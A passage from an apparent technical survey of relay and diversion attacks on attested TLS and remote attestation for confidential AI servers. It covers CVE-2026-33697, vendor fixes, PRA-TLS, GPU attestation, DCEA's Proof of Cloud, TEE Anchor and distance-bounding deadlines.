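| The researchers' own proposal | None yet | Yes | Yes | No |

The early exporter is a value that both sides derive from the ClientHello message before the server replies. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, wrote on 1 March that no existing mechanism reached even level 1. The September table rates the three mechanisms that use the early exporter higher, but none reached level 3, the level of the key that encrypts prompts.

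The researchers suspect that none of these protocols can bind the Evidence to the level 3 key without extra assumptions. That key depends on the server's certificate message, which carries the Evidence, so the Evidence would have to contain a value computed from itself.

### Affected products and fixes

The researchers first told a vendor about the problem on 7 October 2025, and the IETF learned of it on 11 January 2026. Most of the public consequences came later in 2026. The scores below use CVSS, a severity scale that runs up to 10.

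| Date in 2026 | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Cocos AI publishes an advisory on the relay attack | 7.8 |
| 26 March | The flaw enters the public catalogue as CVE-2026-33697, and the EU's cybersecurity agency lists it too | 7.5 |
| 17–23 July | A group in the Confidential Computing Consortium declares its prototype vulnerable and archives it, and the authors of the IETF draft behind it withdraw the draft | None |
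| 29 July | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory on relay attacks in Contrast | 7.4 |
| 16 August | Cocos AI reports a session mix-up on Intel TDX, and that its AMD SEV-SNP check can accept Evidence with an empty binding field | 9.1 each |
| 24 August | Edgeless Systems reports that Contrast's policies miss some substituted software images | 9.0–10.0 |
| 3 September | Privasys reports that five components did not tie Evidence to the session | 7.4 each |
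| 6 September | Privasys reports a diversion flaw and a gap between checking and use | 7.4 and 6.3 |

Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential-computing platform for AI, on both AMD and Intel hardware. Cocos AI's developers accepted the findings in *TLS and TEEs* and published a staged plan to address them. Privasys, which makes attested TLS software, went furthest. On 4 September it archived intra-handshake attestation in two of its libraries and moved them to post-handshake attestation. Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable in the researchers' latest September analysis.

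The firm Trail of Bits had already reviewed the security of Meta's Private Processing, a system built to handle AI requests from WhatsApp. Sardar reports that the reviewers did not find the relay attack and had not used formal methods. Reviewers who read code for mistakes can easily miss this attack, since every component may behave as its designer intended.

The evidence for the flaw is strong. ESORICS 2026, a peer-reviewed conference, accepted the paper, vendors confirmed the attack in their own products, and IETF participants reproduced the result with separate models. Sardar and colleagues compare the CVE's score of 7.5 with lower scores for several attacks on confidential-computing hardware, and call attested TLS one of the ecosystem's weakest links. That comparison needs care because TEE.fail and WireTap have no score, as the manufacturers declared physical attacks out of scope. The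 highest score in the table also belongs to a fault in Contrast's software policies, which is a different problem from relaying.

### Is it only a protocol flaw?

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the researchers broke one way of binding Evidence to a connection, but did not break attestation or the hardware. Van Lare was responding to reports in some headlines that confidential computing was broken. Van Lare is head of engineering at Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software.

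He is right about the source of the mistake. B's quote is genuine, and a better processor would still sign whatever the protocol specified. If the Evidence covers only a nonce, the attack works without any hardware failure.

The reply is weaker when the Evidence covers a public key, because A then needs B's private TLS key. If A's operator read that key out of B's protected memory, the hardware failed. Under the assumptions of Sakurai's scheme, such a leak requires a physical attack, so it matters mainly to a Verifier who suspects the server's owner. If that owner can also extract the processor's signing key, no change to the protocol will stop him, because he can sign Evidence containing any binding value.

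In Van Lare's preferred design, the Verifier attests each enclave before any session exists, releases a secret only to those that pass, and then builds the encrypted connection from that secret. A relay that never received the secret cannot complete the connection. He argues that this also rules out diversion, since an impostor running identical software could not attest. But a diversion attack uses a machine with a genuine TEE and the approved software, which can attest. The design works only if the party releasing the secret also checks which machine is requesting it and sends the secret in a form that only the attested enclave can open. This last requirement raises the binding problem again, at the point where the secret is released.

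### Tying the evidence to a secret of the connection

Every sound repair makes the Evidence depend on something that differs between the two connections in the relay. In the toy example, the Verifier would compute a fingerprint of 9, find 5 in B's Evidence, and reject the connection.

Sardar and his co-authors propose binding the Evidence inside the handshake by adding a value derived from the connection's secrets and changing the CertificateVerify message. This mechanism reached level 2, but they recommend moving to post-handshake attestation, which they believe can reach level 3. Once the handshake is over, all the keys exist and the server's identity has been authenticated. Both ends can then derive an exporter, a value that depends on the secrets of this particular connection. The server sends its Evidence in a second set of certificate, signature and Finished messages. According to IETF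 slides (2026), exporters bind all three messages to the connection, and the Evidence belongs to a fully authenticated endpoint. The formal analysis of this design was still unfinished when it was presented in March 2026, so level 3 had not yet been proved.

With post-handshake attestation, the connection is ready for use before the Evidence arrives, so an application that starts sending prompts as soon as TLS reports success will send them to an unattested machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a gate in the client that prevents this. The gate lets the ClientHello through but holds back everything else, including the client's Finished message, until the server has attested to its public Diffie–Hellman value and the Evidence has passed. Neither side has to change the TLS messages. In the example, B would attest to 19, but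 the Verifier received 11 from A, so the two values would not match. A could pass on 19 instead, but it would then be unable to compute the shared secret, because it does not know B's secret number.

The IETF has not settled on a design. By July, its SEAT working group, which exists to combine attestation with TLS, had adopted a document describing use cases. Two rival protocol drafts were still individual proposals in their latest available versions, from August and September. One attests after the handshake. The other, described by Sheffer (2026) in *Attestation in TLS/DTLS*, attests during the handshake and adds later checks for long connections. Sardar and colleagues object that this early attestation includes no shared secret and remains open to relays, and that the later checks make it unnecessary. In a poll at the group's March meeting, 7 participants had read the then-latest version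 of the early-attestation draft and 19 had not, according to the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*.

### PRA-TLS and the sealing key

*PRA-TLS*, published in October 2026, uses a different kind of secret to deal with a relay inside the server. An SGX enclave cannot run alone; an ordinary application has to start it and pass data in and out. A Verifier who attests only the enclave learns nothing about that application, which may be leaking the data. PRA-TLS therefore adds a trusted background program, the Attester Daemon, which measures the application and obtains a quote from the machine's TPM. A malicious application could forward the daemon's task to a clean machine, so the protocol checks that the enclave and the daemon run on the same processor.

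1. The enclave receives the Verifier's nonce and asks the daemon for Evidence, with the application carrying the messages.
2. The daemon collects the TPM quote and a hash that combines the application's code with the nonce.
3. The daemon's own enclave derives a sealing key, which depends on the processor and on who signed the enclave's code, and encrypts the nonce with it.
4. The first enclave derives its own sealing key and checks the encrypted nonce. If the keys match, it puts the Evidence into its TLS certificate and sends it to the Verifier.

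If the application on A forwards the request to B, the daemon on B encrypts the nonce with B's key. The enclave on A derives a different key, so the comparison fails and no certificate is issued.

The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin, another program for analysing protocols, which verified every property they tested, including resistance to this relay. But their model assumes that the TLS connection is secure, so it cannot reveal the kind of attack that Sardar and colleagues found. PRA-TLS also inherits the diversion problem from RA-TLS, on which it builds. The Verifier can tell from matching keys that two enclaves are in the same machine, but not which machine. The protocol trusts the operating system's kernel and excludes an attacker who moves the TPM to another computer, so it is better suited to defending against a rogue application than against the machine's owner.

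PRA-TLS is also slow. Its median connection took 1,301 ms, about 470 times as long as the 2.758 ms for ordinary TLS. Part of the gap arises because ordinary TLS was tested with a ready-made certificate, while PRA-TLS creates a new one for each connection, which includes about 171 ms to generate a key pair.

### What to look for in a deployment

A reviewer should start with the field of the Evidence that the server's software fills in, usually called the report data. The processor signs whatever the software puts there without interpreting it. The reviewer should find out what the field contains, when in the handshake the server computes it, and whether it depends on a secret specific to the connection, because a nonce and a public key are not enough. The reviewer should also find out where the server generates its private TLS key, whether anyone outside the TEE supplies it, and whether a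 cloned VM would reuse it.

An operator can have server A forward the whole encrypted connection to server B without decrypting it. The Verifier's handshake is then with B, so the check succeeds even if the evidence is perfectly bound to the connection. A customer who sends prompts over that connection is fairly safe, because the prompts go to B. An inspector who connects only to run a check learns nothing useful, because A passes and still receives users' prompts over other connections. The check therefore has to run on the connections that carry the prompts and compare the server's identity with the expected one.

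A reviewer with two test servers, 17 and 18, can try all this directly. The client is set to expect server 17.

| Test | Result in a sound deployment |
|---|---|
| Server 17 opens its own connection to 18, forwards the nonce and returns 18's Evidence | The client rejects the connection |
| The same, after the reviewer deliberately copies 18's private TLS key to 17 | The client still rejects it |
| Server 17 forwards the whole encrypted connection to 18 | The client rejects it because the identity is wrong |
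| The server returns Evidence with an empty report data field | The client rejects it |
| The server delays its Evidence by ten seconds | No prompt leaves the client during those ten seconds |

A deployment whose Evidence covers only a nonce and a public key may pass the first test but will fail the second. A reviewer who skips the copied-key test could therefore approve the design behind CVE-2026-33697.

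## Binding the evidence to one machine and one site

A client can reject server 18 as a substitute for server 17 only if it already has a way to recognise server 17. This requires a record linking an identifier to one physical machine. If the rule concerns location, the record must also link the machine to a building, and someone has to notice if the machine is moved elsewhere.

### Recording each device's identity

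Making this record is called enrolment. The manufacturer's certificate supplies part of the record, but somebody has to complete it at installation by reading the identifier from the machine and recording it with the serial number and rack position.

On many chips, a record of the key that signs the quotes would soon be out of date. Sakurai points out that these attestation keys change with every security update, so he instead records a chip ID, which is unique to each processor. Intel's version, the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), appears in the certificate that normally comes with a quote, while AMD's appears in the attestation report itself. On an NVIDIA H100, the attestation key depends on the firmware, so the Verifier should record the certificate for the chip's permanent identity key.

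Even Intel's identifier can change, because the owner can reset it. After a reset, the machine no longer matches its record and somebody has to enrol it again. Sakurai still suggests a reset when a machine arrives, so that anything an attacker extracted during delivery becomes useless.

Enrolling a machine reduces privacy. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security firm's study of confidential GPU servers, explains that an Intel machine encrypts its PPID before sending it to Intel's certification service so that an observer can't link its requests. A Verifier with a list of PPIDs can follow one machine from customer to customer, and a published list lets competitors count a company's servers. Rezabek and colleagues add that certificates for a cloud provider's virtual TPMs often reveal the region and zone. They suggest checking these details inside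 the confidential VM and releasing only a yes or no, or using a zero-knowledge proof, which would show the Verifier that the machine belongs to an approved provider without revealing which one. A regulator entitled to know where every machine is has little need for either method.

Sakurai's tool enrols a machine in about 7 ms, so the computing for 64 servers would take less than half a second. Visiting them takes far longer. If an inspector needs 30 minutes to find each server, confirm its serial number and check its seals, the 64 servers take 32 hours, and replacing a processor means another visit.

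### Root of trust identification

An inspector standing in front of a server can still record the wrong chip, because malware inside may forward the request elsewhere. De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020), in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, gave the general difficulty its name. A root of trust is the component on which all other checks depend, such as a TPM. The problem is to decide whether a public key $pk$ came from the root of trust inside one particular device, $A$. A protocol solves it if

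$\Pr[\text{accept} \mid pk \text{ came from } A] = 1 - \mathrm{negl}(l)$

$\Pr[\text{accept} \mid pk \text{ did not come from } A] = \mathrm{negl}(l)$

where $l$ is a security setting chosen by the designer and $\mathrm{negl}(l)$ is at most $1/2^l$. With $l = 128$, the chance of accepting the wrong chip is below 1 in 10³⁸.

The obvious remedies all fail. Over a wireless link, a second device nearby can answer first. A cable prevents that, but malware at the other end can still relay the challenge to an accomplice device. If the chip accepts challenges only through its own cable port, the attacker can connect his own machine to the accomplice device and repeat the inspector's challenge through that port. De Oliveira Nunes and his co-authors conclude that if one machine can deliver a challenge, another can replay it.

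Their solution uses a human finger.

1. The inspector's device scans the inspector's fingerprint and chooses a random challenge.
2. It locks the challenge in a "fuzzy vault", which only a new scan of the same finger will open, and sends the vault to the unidentified chip.
3. The inspector touches the fingerprint sensor on device $A$.
4. The sensor has a direct connection to $A$'s chip, so only that chip receives the scan. It opens the vault and signs the challenge.
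5. The inspector's device checks the signature and accepts the key.

The vault encodes the challenge as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree $d$. The inspector's device places the features of the fingerprint on the polynomial's curve and hides them among many more random points. Anyone with $d+1$ points from the curve can reconstruct it, so a parabola, which has degree 2, needs three. Without the finger, an attacker can't tell which points are on the curve.

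The fingerprint does not have to identify anyone, so anyone's finger works. A Verifier who can't visit can send someone with a device that has already passed, and that device scans the finger on the Verifier's behalf.

AI servers do not normally have a fingerprint sensor wired to their security chip. The protocol also assumes that nobody has altered the hardware, which is a poor assumption when the owner is under suspicion. An inspector needs an input that reaches the local chip and can't go anywhere else. Disconnecting a server from every network while reading its identifier comes fairly close to providing this, as long as nobody has hidden a second chip or a copied key inside.

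How long the result lasts depends on the chip. If the chip keeps creating new keys that a Verifier can't link to one another, the inspector has to repeat the procedure for every session. If it has a permanent ID, once is enough until someone resets that ID. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues argue that measuring distance would not replace the procedure, because several devices may be within range. A rack full of identical GPUs would certainly have several within range.

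### How an NVIDIA GPU attests

An AI server has at least two devices to identify, the processor and the GPU. Intel describes them as independent TEEs, which have required attestation from two different services. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the H100 GPU's side of attestation by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip, much of which NVIDIA has not documented.

1. The GPU's security processors check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it.
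2. NVIDIA's driver, inside the confidential VM, performs a handshake with the GPU using SPDM, a standard protocol with which hardware components authenticate each other and agree on keys. The result is a master secret that the driver and the GPU share.
3. The driver and the GPU derive separate keys from it for commands, memory transfers and other traffic.
4. The GPU blocks the host, meaning the software outside the confidential VM, from its protected memory and nearly all its control registers.
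5. Checking software inside the confidential VM collects the GPU's certificates and signed report, asks NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate has been revoked, and checks the report.
6. If everything passes, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

Gu and colleagues found 44 derived keys, and CENSUS also counted 44 in use. The keys protect data on PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU, where the operator could otherwise read or change it.

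The protection has small gaps. Gu and colleagues read the GPU's control registers as a hostile host would. They found that 99.78 per cent of the readings were zero, but 1,042 locations returned other values, and NVIDIA has not published what all of them do. The driver also leaves some information about its commands unencrypted, which an attacker could use to follow the sequence of commands and perhaps to repeat or skip some of them. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

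### What ties the GPU to the confidential VM

Nothing in the GPU's report identifies the processor beside it. The only link between the two is the session from step 2, and a remote Verifier has no access to that session's secret. The Verifier has to trust that the driver set up the session with the same GPU whose report it passes on.

CENSUS found that the GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads but not the driver itself, so a malicious driver could tamper with the session and still obtain a valid report. The driver's integrity has to be verified from the processor's side, through a quote that covers the driver or checks on the disk image that contains it. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential VMs, accordingly makes the processor the anchor of trust and adds the GPU's evidence to a combined report for the server.

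In early 2025 CENSUS tried to attest both the Intel TDX and H100 parts of a Google Cloud server. Intel's joint attestation service did not work there, so the team connected the two checks itself.

1. The client sends a nonce. The confidential VM creates a key pair and a certificate, and returns a TDX quote covering the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
2. The client checks the quote and opens an encrypted connection, accepting only that certificate.
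3. Over this connection, the client asks for the GPU's attestation. The confidential VM checks the GPU and returns a signed token.
4. The client checks the token with NVIDIA's service and uploads its work over the same connection.

The GPU's token is tied to the machine that produced the quote, as long as the software on that machine is trustworthy. The server chooses the GPU's nonce, so the client also depends on that software to ensure that the token is fresh. The quote covers only a nonce and a certificate, so it cannot stop a relay if the certificate's private key leaks.

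The arrangement fails if the operator can forge the processor's quote. Chuang and colleagues could forge it, which let them present another computer's GPU attestation as their own without attacking the GPU.

Joint attestation has since become easier to obtain. Intel (2026) offers a single procedure for attesting a confidential VM and its NVIDIA GPUs, covering the H100 and the newer B200. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes a common format for the results. The format has an optional field for whether all the components are provably bound to each other, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The draft doesn't specify what test a verification service must run before entering "true", so a customer would need to ask the service what it checked.

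The draft also assumes that the set of GPUs stays fixed after the server is set up. Adding a GPU later invalidates the result, so something else has to prevent it. Kostal and colleagues further assume that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. Large models often need several GPUs to share data this way, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes systems that encrypt those links to protect it.

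Until the binding is stronger, a Verifier can record which GPUs belong in which server. For 64 servers with eight GPUs each, the list would contain 512 GPU identities. The Verifier could then detect a report from an undeclared GPU, but not one from a declared GPU that the operator has moved to another building.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to show that a confidential VM is running in a known provider's data centre. The resulting evidence, which they call a Proof of Cloud, combines two roots of trust. The processor's manufacturer vouches for the confidential VM, as usual, and the cloud provider vouches for a TPM by issuing the certificate for its endorsement key. The provider can vouch for location because it knows which TPMs are in its buildings, whereas the manufacturer doesn't know where its processor ended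 up.

DCEA covers two kinds of rental. In the first, the provider runs the hypervisor (the software that creates and manages virtual machines) and supplies a virtual TPM, a program that does a TPM's job for one virtual machine. In the second, called bare metal, a customer rents a whole server and installs the host software. The customer could then install something hostile to the users of a service running on the server, though the server is still in the provider's building.

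Intel TDX and the TPM overlap as roots of trust because both record how the virtual machine started. TDX stores its measurements in a launch register, MRTD, and in runtime registers called RTMRs, and the TPM uses numbered registers called PCRs.

| What the registers measure | TPM registers | TDX register |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | PCR 0 | MRTD |
| Firmware data and settings | PCRs 1 and 7 | RTMR 0 |
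| Operating system kernel and start-up settings | PCRs 2–5 | RTMR 1 |
| Applications and other user software | PCRs 8–15 | RTMR 2 |

The values do not always match directly, so software may have to rebuild them from the log of start-up events. CENSUS tested a similar approach on Google Cloud. It predicted RTMR 1 exactly from the start-up log and reproduced MRTD with a Google tool, but did not attempt RTMR 0, which is harder to predict. DCEA does not yet work with AMD SEV-SNP, which measures the launch but has no equivalent of the runtime registers. Arm's design includes such registers, but Rezabek and colleagues knew of no Arm hardware on the market that supports it.

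On a bare-metal server, the full procedure is as follows.

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the hypervisor, the virtual TPM and a small attestation program into PCRs 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key that works only while PCRs 17 and 18 hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a digest of the public key, which connects it to the provider's certificate.
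3. The Verifier sends a nonce $n$. The confidential VM obtains a quote from the virtual TPM and puts $\mathrm{SHA384}(AK_{pub} \,|\, n)$ into the report data of its own TDX quote, where $AK_{pub}$ is the virtual TPM's public key.
4. The Verifier checks both certificate chains, the nonce and the hash, and compares the two sets of registers.

### The mix-and-match attack

DCEA is meant to stop an operator who runs the confidential VM on a private machine and forwards only the TPM requests to an honest machine in the cloud. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match attack. Each piece of evidence in it is genuine on its own.

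They rely on three defences. If the two machines run different software, their registers will differ. If the confidential VM has recorded its local virtual TPM's key, a quote signed with another key won't match the hash. And the operator can't copy the cloud machine's key to the private one, because it works only on the machine where the virtual TPM created it.

These defences appear to leave a gap when both machines run the same software. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that identical software produces identical register values, so a match does not show that the quotes came from the same machine. The confidential VM also receives the virtual TPM's key through the host, which the attacker controls. The host on the private machine could therefore forward the request to the cloud machine and return that machine's quote and public key. The confidential VM would then hash the cloud machine's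 public key and the hash would match, without the operator having to move the corresponding private key.

The TDX quote contains an identifier for the processor, and Rezabek and colleagues count it among the things that make a machine unique. But their checks do not include comparing it with a record of which processor and TPM belong to the same machine. Adding that comparison would stop the attack, but it would require enrolling every machine.

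*Mind the Gap*, a later paper by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), also mentions time limits that would reveal long forwarding paths. A virtual TPM takes about 300 ms to produce a quote. Forwarding the request over 300 km of optical fibre and returning the quote adds roughly 3 ms, so a limit on the whole exchange would have to be very tight to detect the forwarding.

### What the security proof covers

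Rezabek and colleagues also give a mathematical proof, using a method called universal composability. They describe an ideal TEE with a built-in command that returns a genuine proof of location, and argue that no observer could distinguish the real protocol from it, even if an attacker controls the host. If that is right, any attack on the real protocol would also have to work on the ideal TEE, where cheating is impossible by definition.

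The researchers first use an existing theorem to reduce the task to showing that the software DCEA adds to the confidential VM behaves like the ideal command. They then construct a simulator, an imaginary program that imitates the TPM and the attacker's view of it, and show how it handles a forwarded TPM request. Finally, they argue that an observer who could tell the two cases apart would have to forge a hardware signature.

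The third step is the weak one because it assumes that a forwarded request must fail, since the distant machine will either lack the protected key or have the wrong register values. But a cloud machine running the approved software has both the key and the right values. The proof therefore supports the claim that nobody can use the key away from its machine, but it doesn't seem to rule out forwarding the request to that machine. The second step also uses a transformation of signatures that is a conjecture in the underlying framework.

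### The Google Cloud prototype

Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype on Google Cloud, the only one of five providers they compared that fully supported both kinds of rental. They ran each operation 500 times.

| Operation | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Quote from a virtual TPM | 0.3 s |
| Quote from a physical TPM | 0.55 s |
| TDX quote on Google Cloud | 0.05 s |
| TDX quote on a local bare-metal machine | 1.1 s |
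| Comparing the registers | 0.2 s |

They put the total at roughly 0.6 s with the virtual TPM and Google's faster TDX quote. With the physical TPM and the local machine, the total is 1.85 s. The time for comparing registers is an estimate based on a similar task, rebuilding a TPM's event log. Either total is acceptable for a check made once when a customer connects, and the two quotes can run in parallel.

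### Would a provider attack its own hardware?

DCEA relies on the cloud provider to keep its buildings secure and issue certificates honestly. Rezabek and colleagues defend this by arguing that a provider caught tampering with customers' machines would lose far more in reputation and future sales than it could gain.

That argument is persuasive for a bank renting a server from a large cloud company, but less so if the provider is unlikely to be caught, and neither quote would reveal a device fitted between the processor and its memory. The argument also concerns the company's interests, whereas a single technician with a key to the server room might take a bribe. DCEA accounts for an insider who controls the host software, but not for one who tampers with the hardware.

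For a regulator, the assumption fails completely if the company under suspicion owns the data centre, because under DCEA the company would then be certifying its own machines.

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach also concede that a Proof of Cloud shows only that the machine was in the provider's inventory at some point, so a colluding data centre operator could later move it elsewhere. They describe this problem for Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), Intel's scheme in which the owner signs a statement listing a machine's identifier. The moved machine would still pass the check until the statement expired or the provider updated its inventory. A TPM's certificate has the same weakness, since the TPM travels with the server.

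### TEE Anchor

TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, does not use the TPM. The organisation that manages a machine checks the manufacturer's certificate or attestation report, extracts the chip ID and signs a certificate for it. A Verifier performs ordinary attestation, then checks the organisation's certificate and compares its chip ID with the one in the quote. A relayed quote fails because it contains another machine's ID.

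The organisation can revoke a certificate itself when it sells a machine or suspects a break-in, without waiting for Intel or AMD. It can use the same system for both companies' processors. Sakurai also tested Arm's version, but only in an emulator.

The extra check took 5.2 ms on Intel TDX. DCEA's additional steps, the virtual TPM quote and the register comparison, take about 500 ms, roughly 100 times as long. However, DCEA can show on a bare-metal server that the hypervisor is approved, while TEE Anchor provides no evidence about the hypervisor. This matters because some attacks extract secrets from a confidential VM by manipulating the hypervisor.

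Sakurai compares several other ways to connect a machine with an organisation.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, on behalf of a registered cloud provider | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Intel's POE | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX |
| DCEA | The cloud provider, through the TPM's certificate | Intel TDX so far |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm |
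| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Those with a registered chip ID |

The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chip IDs and locations. Before adding a machine, its members may have to witness it in person or fit it with tamper-evident radio tags. Sakurai regards this as expensive compared with letting each organisation sign for its own machines. But for a Verifier who suspects the owner, the outside witnesses are worth the expense. A regulator could get a similar benefit from TEE Anchor by inspecting the machines and signing the certificates itself, since the design does not require the signer to be the owner.

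### One server in a data centre and one in a private room

Suppose an operator has two identical servers. The first is in a certified data centre, has chip ID 1001 and contains a TPM that the provider has certified. The second is in a private room, has chip ID 2002 and contains an ordinary TPM. Both run the approved image, so their registers hold the same values. The operator wants to process customers' data on the server in the private room but have the Verifier accept it as the one in the data centre.

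Plain attestation checks only the TDX quote. Enrolment also requires the chip ID to be on a list that contains only 1001. TEE Anchor does the same with certificates. The Proof of Cloud column uses DCEA's published checks, and the last column adds a record that chip 1001 and the certified TPM are in the same machine.

| Evidence presented | Plain attestation | Enrolment | Proof of Cloud | Proof of Cloud with paired IDs |
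|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both quotes from the data centre | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Both quotes from the private room | Pass | Fail: 2002 is not listed | Fail: the provider has not certified the TPM | Fail |
| TDX quote from the private room with its own TPM key in the hash; TPM quote from the data centre | Pass | Fail | Fail: the hash does not match | Fail |
| The same, but the host gives the private confidential VM the data centre's TPM key | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail: 2002 does not belong with this TPM |
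| TDX quote forged with the private server's extracted key; TPM quote from the data centre | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Both quotes from the data centre, while the private server handles the data | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Both quotes from the first server, after the operator has moved it to the private room | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The forged quote fails wherever the Verifier checks the chip ID, because the extracted key belongs to chip 2002.

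In the sixth row, the evidence is accurate but describes a server that isn't doing the work. Tying the quotes to the connection that carries the customers' data would expose this. In the last row, somebody has to notice that the server has gone, either by visiting or by measuring network delay. Short-lived endorsements limit how long a missing server can keep passing. If an endorsement lasts a year and the server leaves on day 10, the server can pass for another 355 days unless somebody revokes the endorsement. With a 30-day endorsement, it could pass for only 20 more days, provided that someone confirms the server is still in its rack before signing the next one.

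## Setting a time limit that a relay cannot meet

Passing a challenge to another machine takes time, because no signal travels faster than light. A Verifier who knows how quickly a server normally answers can set a deadline and reject any later answer. If the clock stays at the declared site, a deadline can also reveal that a listed server is no longer there. But the deadline must be long enough for an honest server to meet, and an attacker can use any spare time for a relay.

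### How far away a relay partner can be

Let $D$ be the deadline and $t_a$ the shortest time in which the attacker's fastest device could compute the answer. The difference is the slack:

$s = D - t_a$

During the slack, the challenge has to reach the relay partner and the answer has to come back. If the partner is at distance $d$ and signals travel at speed $v$, the journey takes $2d/v$. A relay can succeed only if this is no longer than $s$, so

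$d \le \dfrac{v s}{2}$

Light travels about 300 km in one millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. A relayed signal must travel out and back, so one millisecond of slack allows a relay partner up to 150 km away at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 100 km away over fibre. In the earlier example, server B was 300 km from server A, so a relay between them needs at least 2 ms. To exclude a server 10 m away in the same hall, the Verifier must keep the slack below 67 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

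A relay would probably use fibre, but the vacuum figure is safer because radio signals travel through air at almost that speed. Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, reject ultrasound for distance checks for a similar reason. Sound is about a million times slower than light, so an attacker could send the message by radio and have it arrive early.

The distance in the formula starts at the Verifier's clock, which may be far from the server. If the clock is in an office 500 km from server 17, the round trip over fibre takes 5 ms, and the deadline has to allow for it even when the server is honest. An operator who can divert the traffic could then answer from anywhere within 500 km of the office. The tightest checks therefore put the clock beside the server. Using a distant clock to estimate which country a chip is in is a different problem.

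Answering early doesn't help the attacker. *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* (2026) proves this for a quantum version of the check. If an answer arrives on time from beyond the distance limit, it must have left before the challenge could reach the sender, so it can only be a guess.

### Where the slack comes from

Suppose the Verifier attaches a clock to server 17 and times a computation that usually takes 10 ms. Honest runs occasionally take 10.6 ms, and the link to the clock sometimes adds 0.3 ms, so the Verifier sets the deadline at 10.9 ms. The operator has a newer processor elsewhere that does the same computation in 9.5 ms.

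| Source of slack | Time | Distance over fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the honest server | 0.6 ms | 60 km |
| Variation in the link (jitter) | 0.3 ms | 30 km |
| The attacker's faster processor | 0.5 ms | 50 km |
| Total | 1.4 ms | 140 km |

*Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) gives the usual formula for a deadline as

$t_{thr} = \dfrac{2 d_{max}}{c} + t_{max}$

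where $d_{max}$ is the greatest distance the Verifier wants to allow, $c$ is the speed of light and $t_{max}$ is the longest processing time. An attacker whose device needs only $t_a$ can be farther away than $d_{max}$, by $c(t_{max} - t_a)/2$. If the Verifier intends a limit of 10 m and the attacker saves one microsecond (a millionth of a second) of processing, the real limit is 160 m.

Jitter alone can make a deadline useless. *5G CATS* (2026), a scheme for checking chips over mobile networks, sets its deadline so that 99.9 per cent of honest answers arrive in time. In simulations of ordinary 5G, that deadline was 56.4 ms even with the checking station beside the network's core. Light takes only 20 ms to travel 3,000 km and back, so an attacker that far away could answer in time.

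*Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) describes an attestation prototype that accepts answers for 10 seconds, a limit meant to catch a compromised machine that stalls after receiving the challenge. A real deployment would need to adjust this limit. It would not stop a relay, because a signal could travel to a partner 1.5 million km away and back in 10 seconds.

The hardest part of setting the limit is estimating how much faster the attacker's hardware might be, because the Verifier can't measure the attacker's machine. Avoine and colleagues warn that an attacker can overclock a contactless card, running it faster than its designer intended, and use the time saved for a relay. Longer computations give the attacker more time. A 5 per cent speed-up saves 0.5 ms on a 10 ms task, enough for a signal to travel 75 km and back in a vacuum. On a task of 10 microseconds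 (µs), the same speed-up allows only 75 m each way. Timed computations on GPUs have the same problem, and can run for much longer.

### Distance-bounding protocols

A distance-bounding protocol reduces the slack by leaving almost nothing to compute while the clock is running. *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994), a Eurocrypt 1993 paper, described the first one based on timing single bits. The version for a prover that the Verifier does not trust has three phases.

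1. Slow preparation: the prover chooses $n$ random bits, $M_1$ to $M_n$, and sends the Verifier a hash of them. The hash commits the prover to these bits without revealing them.
2. Rapid exchange: the Verifier sends a random bit $C_i$ and starts the clock. The prover immediately returns $R_i = C_i \oplus M_i$, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. They do this $n$ times.
3. Final check: the prover reveals its bits and signs all the challenges and answers. The Verifier checks the hash, the signature, the answers and the times.

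The signature may take as long as it likes, because it comes after the timed part.

If the prover is too far away to respond in time, server A has to answer in its place. A doesn't know $M_i$, so it has to guess each answer and is right half the time. It could question the real prover beforehand using guessed challenges, but the prover's final signature would then cover those challenges, which match the Verifier's only if A guessed every one correctly. Either way, the chance of passing over $n$ rounds is $(1/2)^n$, which for 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576.

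Hancke and Kuhn designed a simpler protocol for contactless cards, which have little computing power. The card and the Verifier share a secret key $K$.

1. The Verifier sends a nonce. Both sides feed it and $K$ into the same function and split the result into two rows of $n$ bits.
2. In each rapid round, the Verifier sends a random 0 or 1. The card returns the next bit from row 0 or row 1 accordingly, and destroys the corresponding bit in the other row.
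3. The Verifier compares the answers with its own copy of the rows and checks the times.

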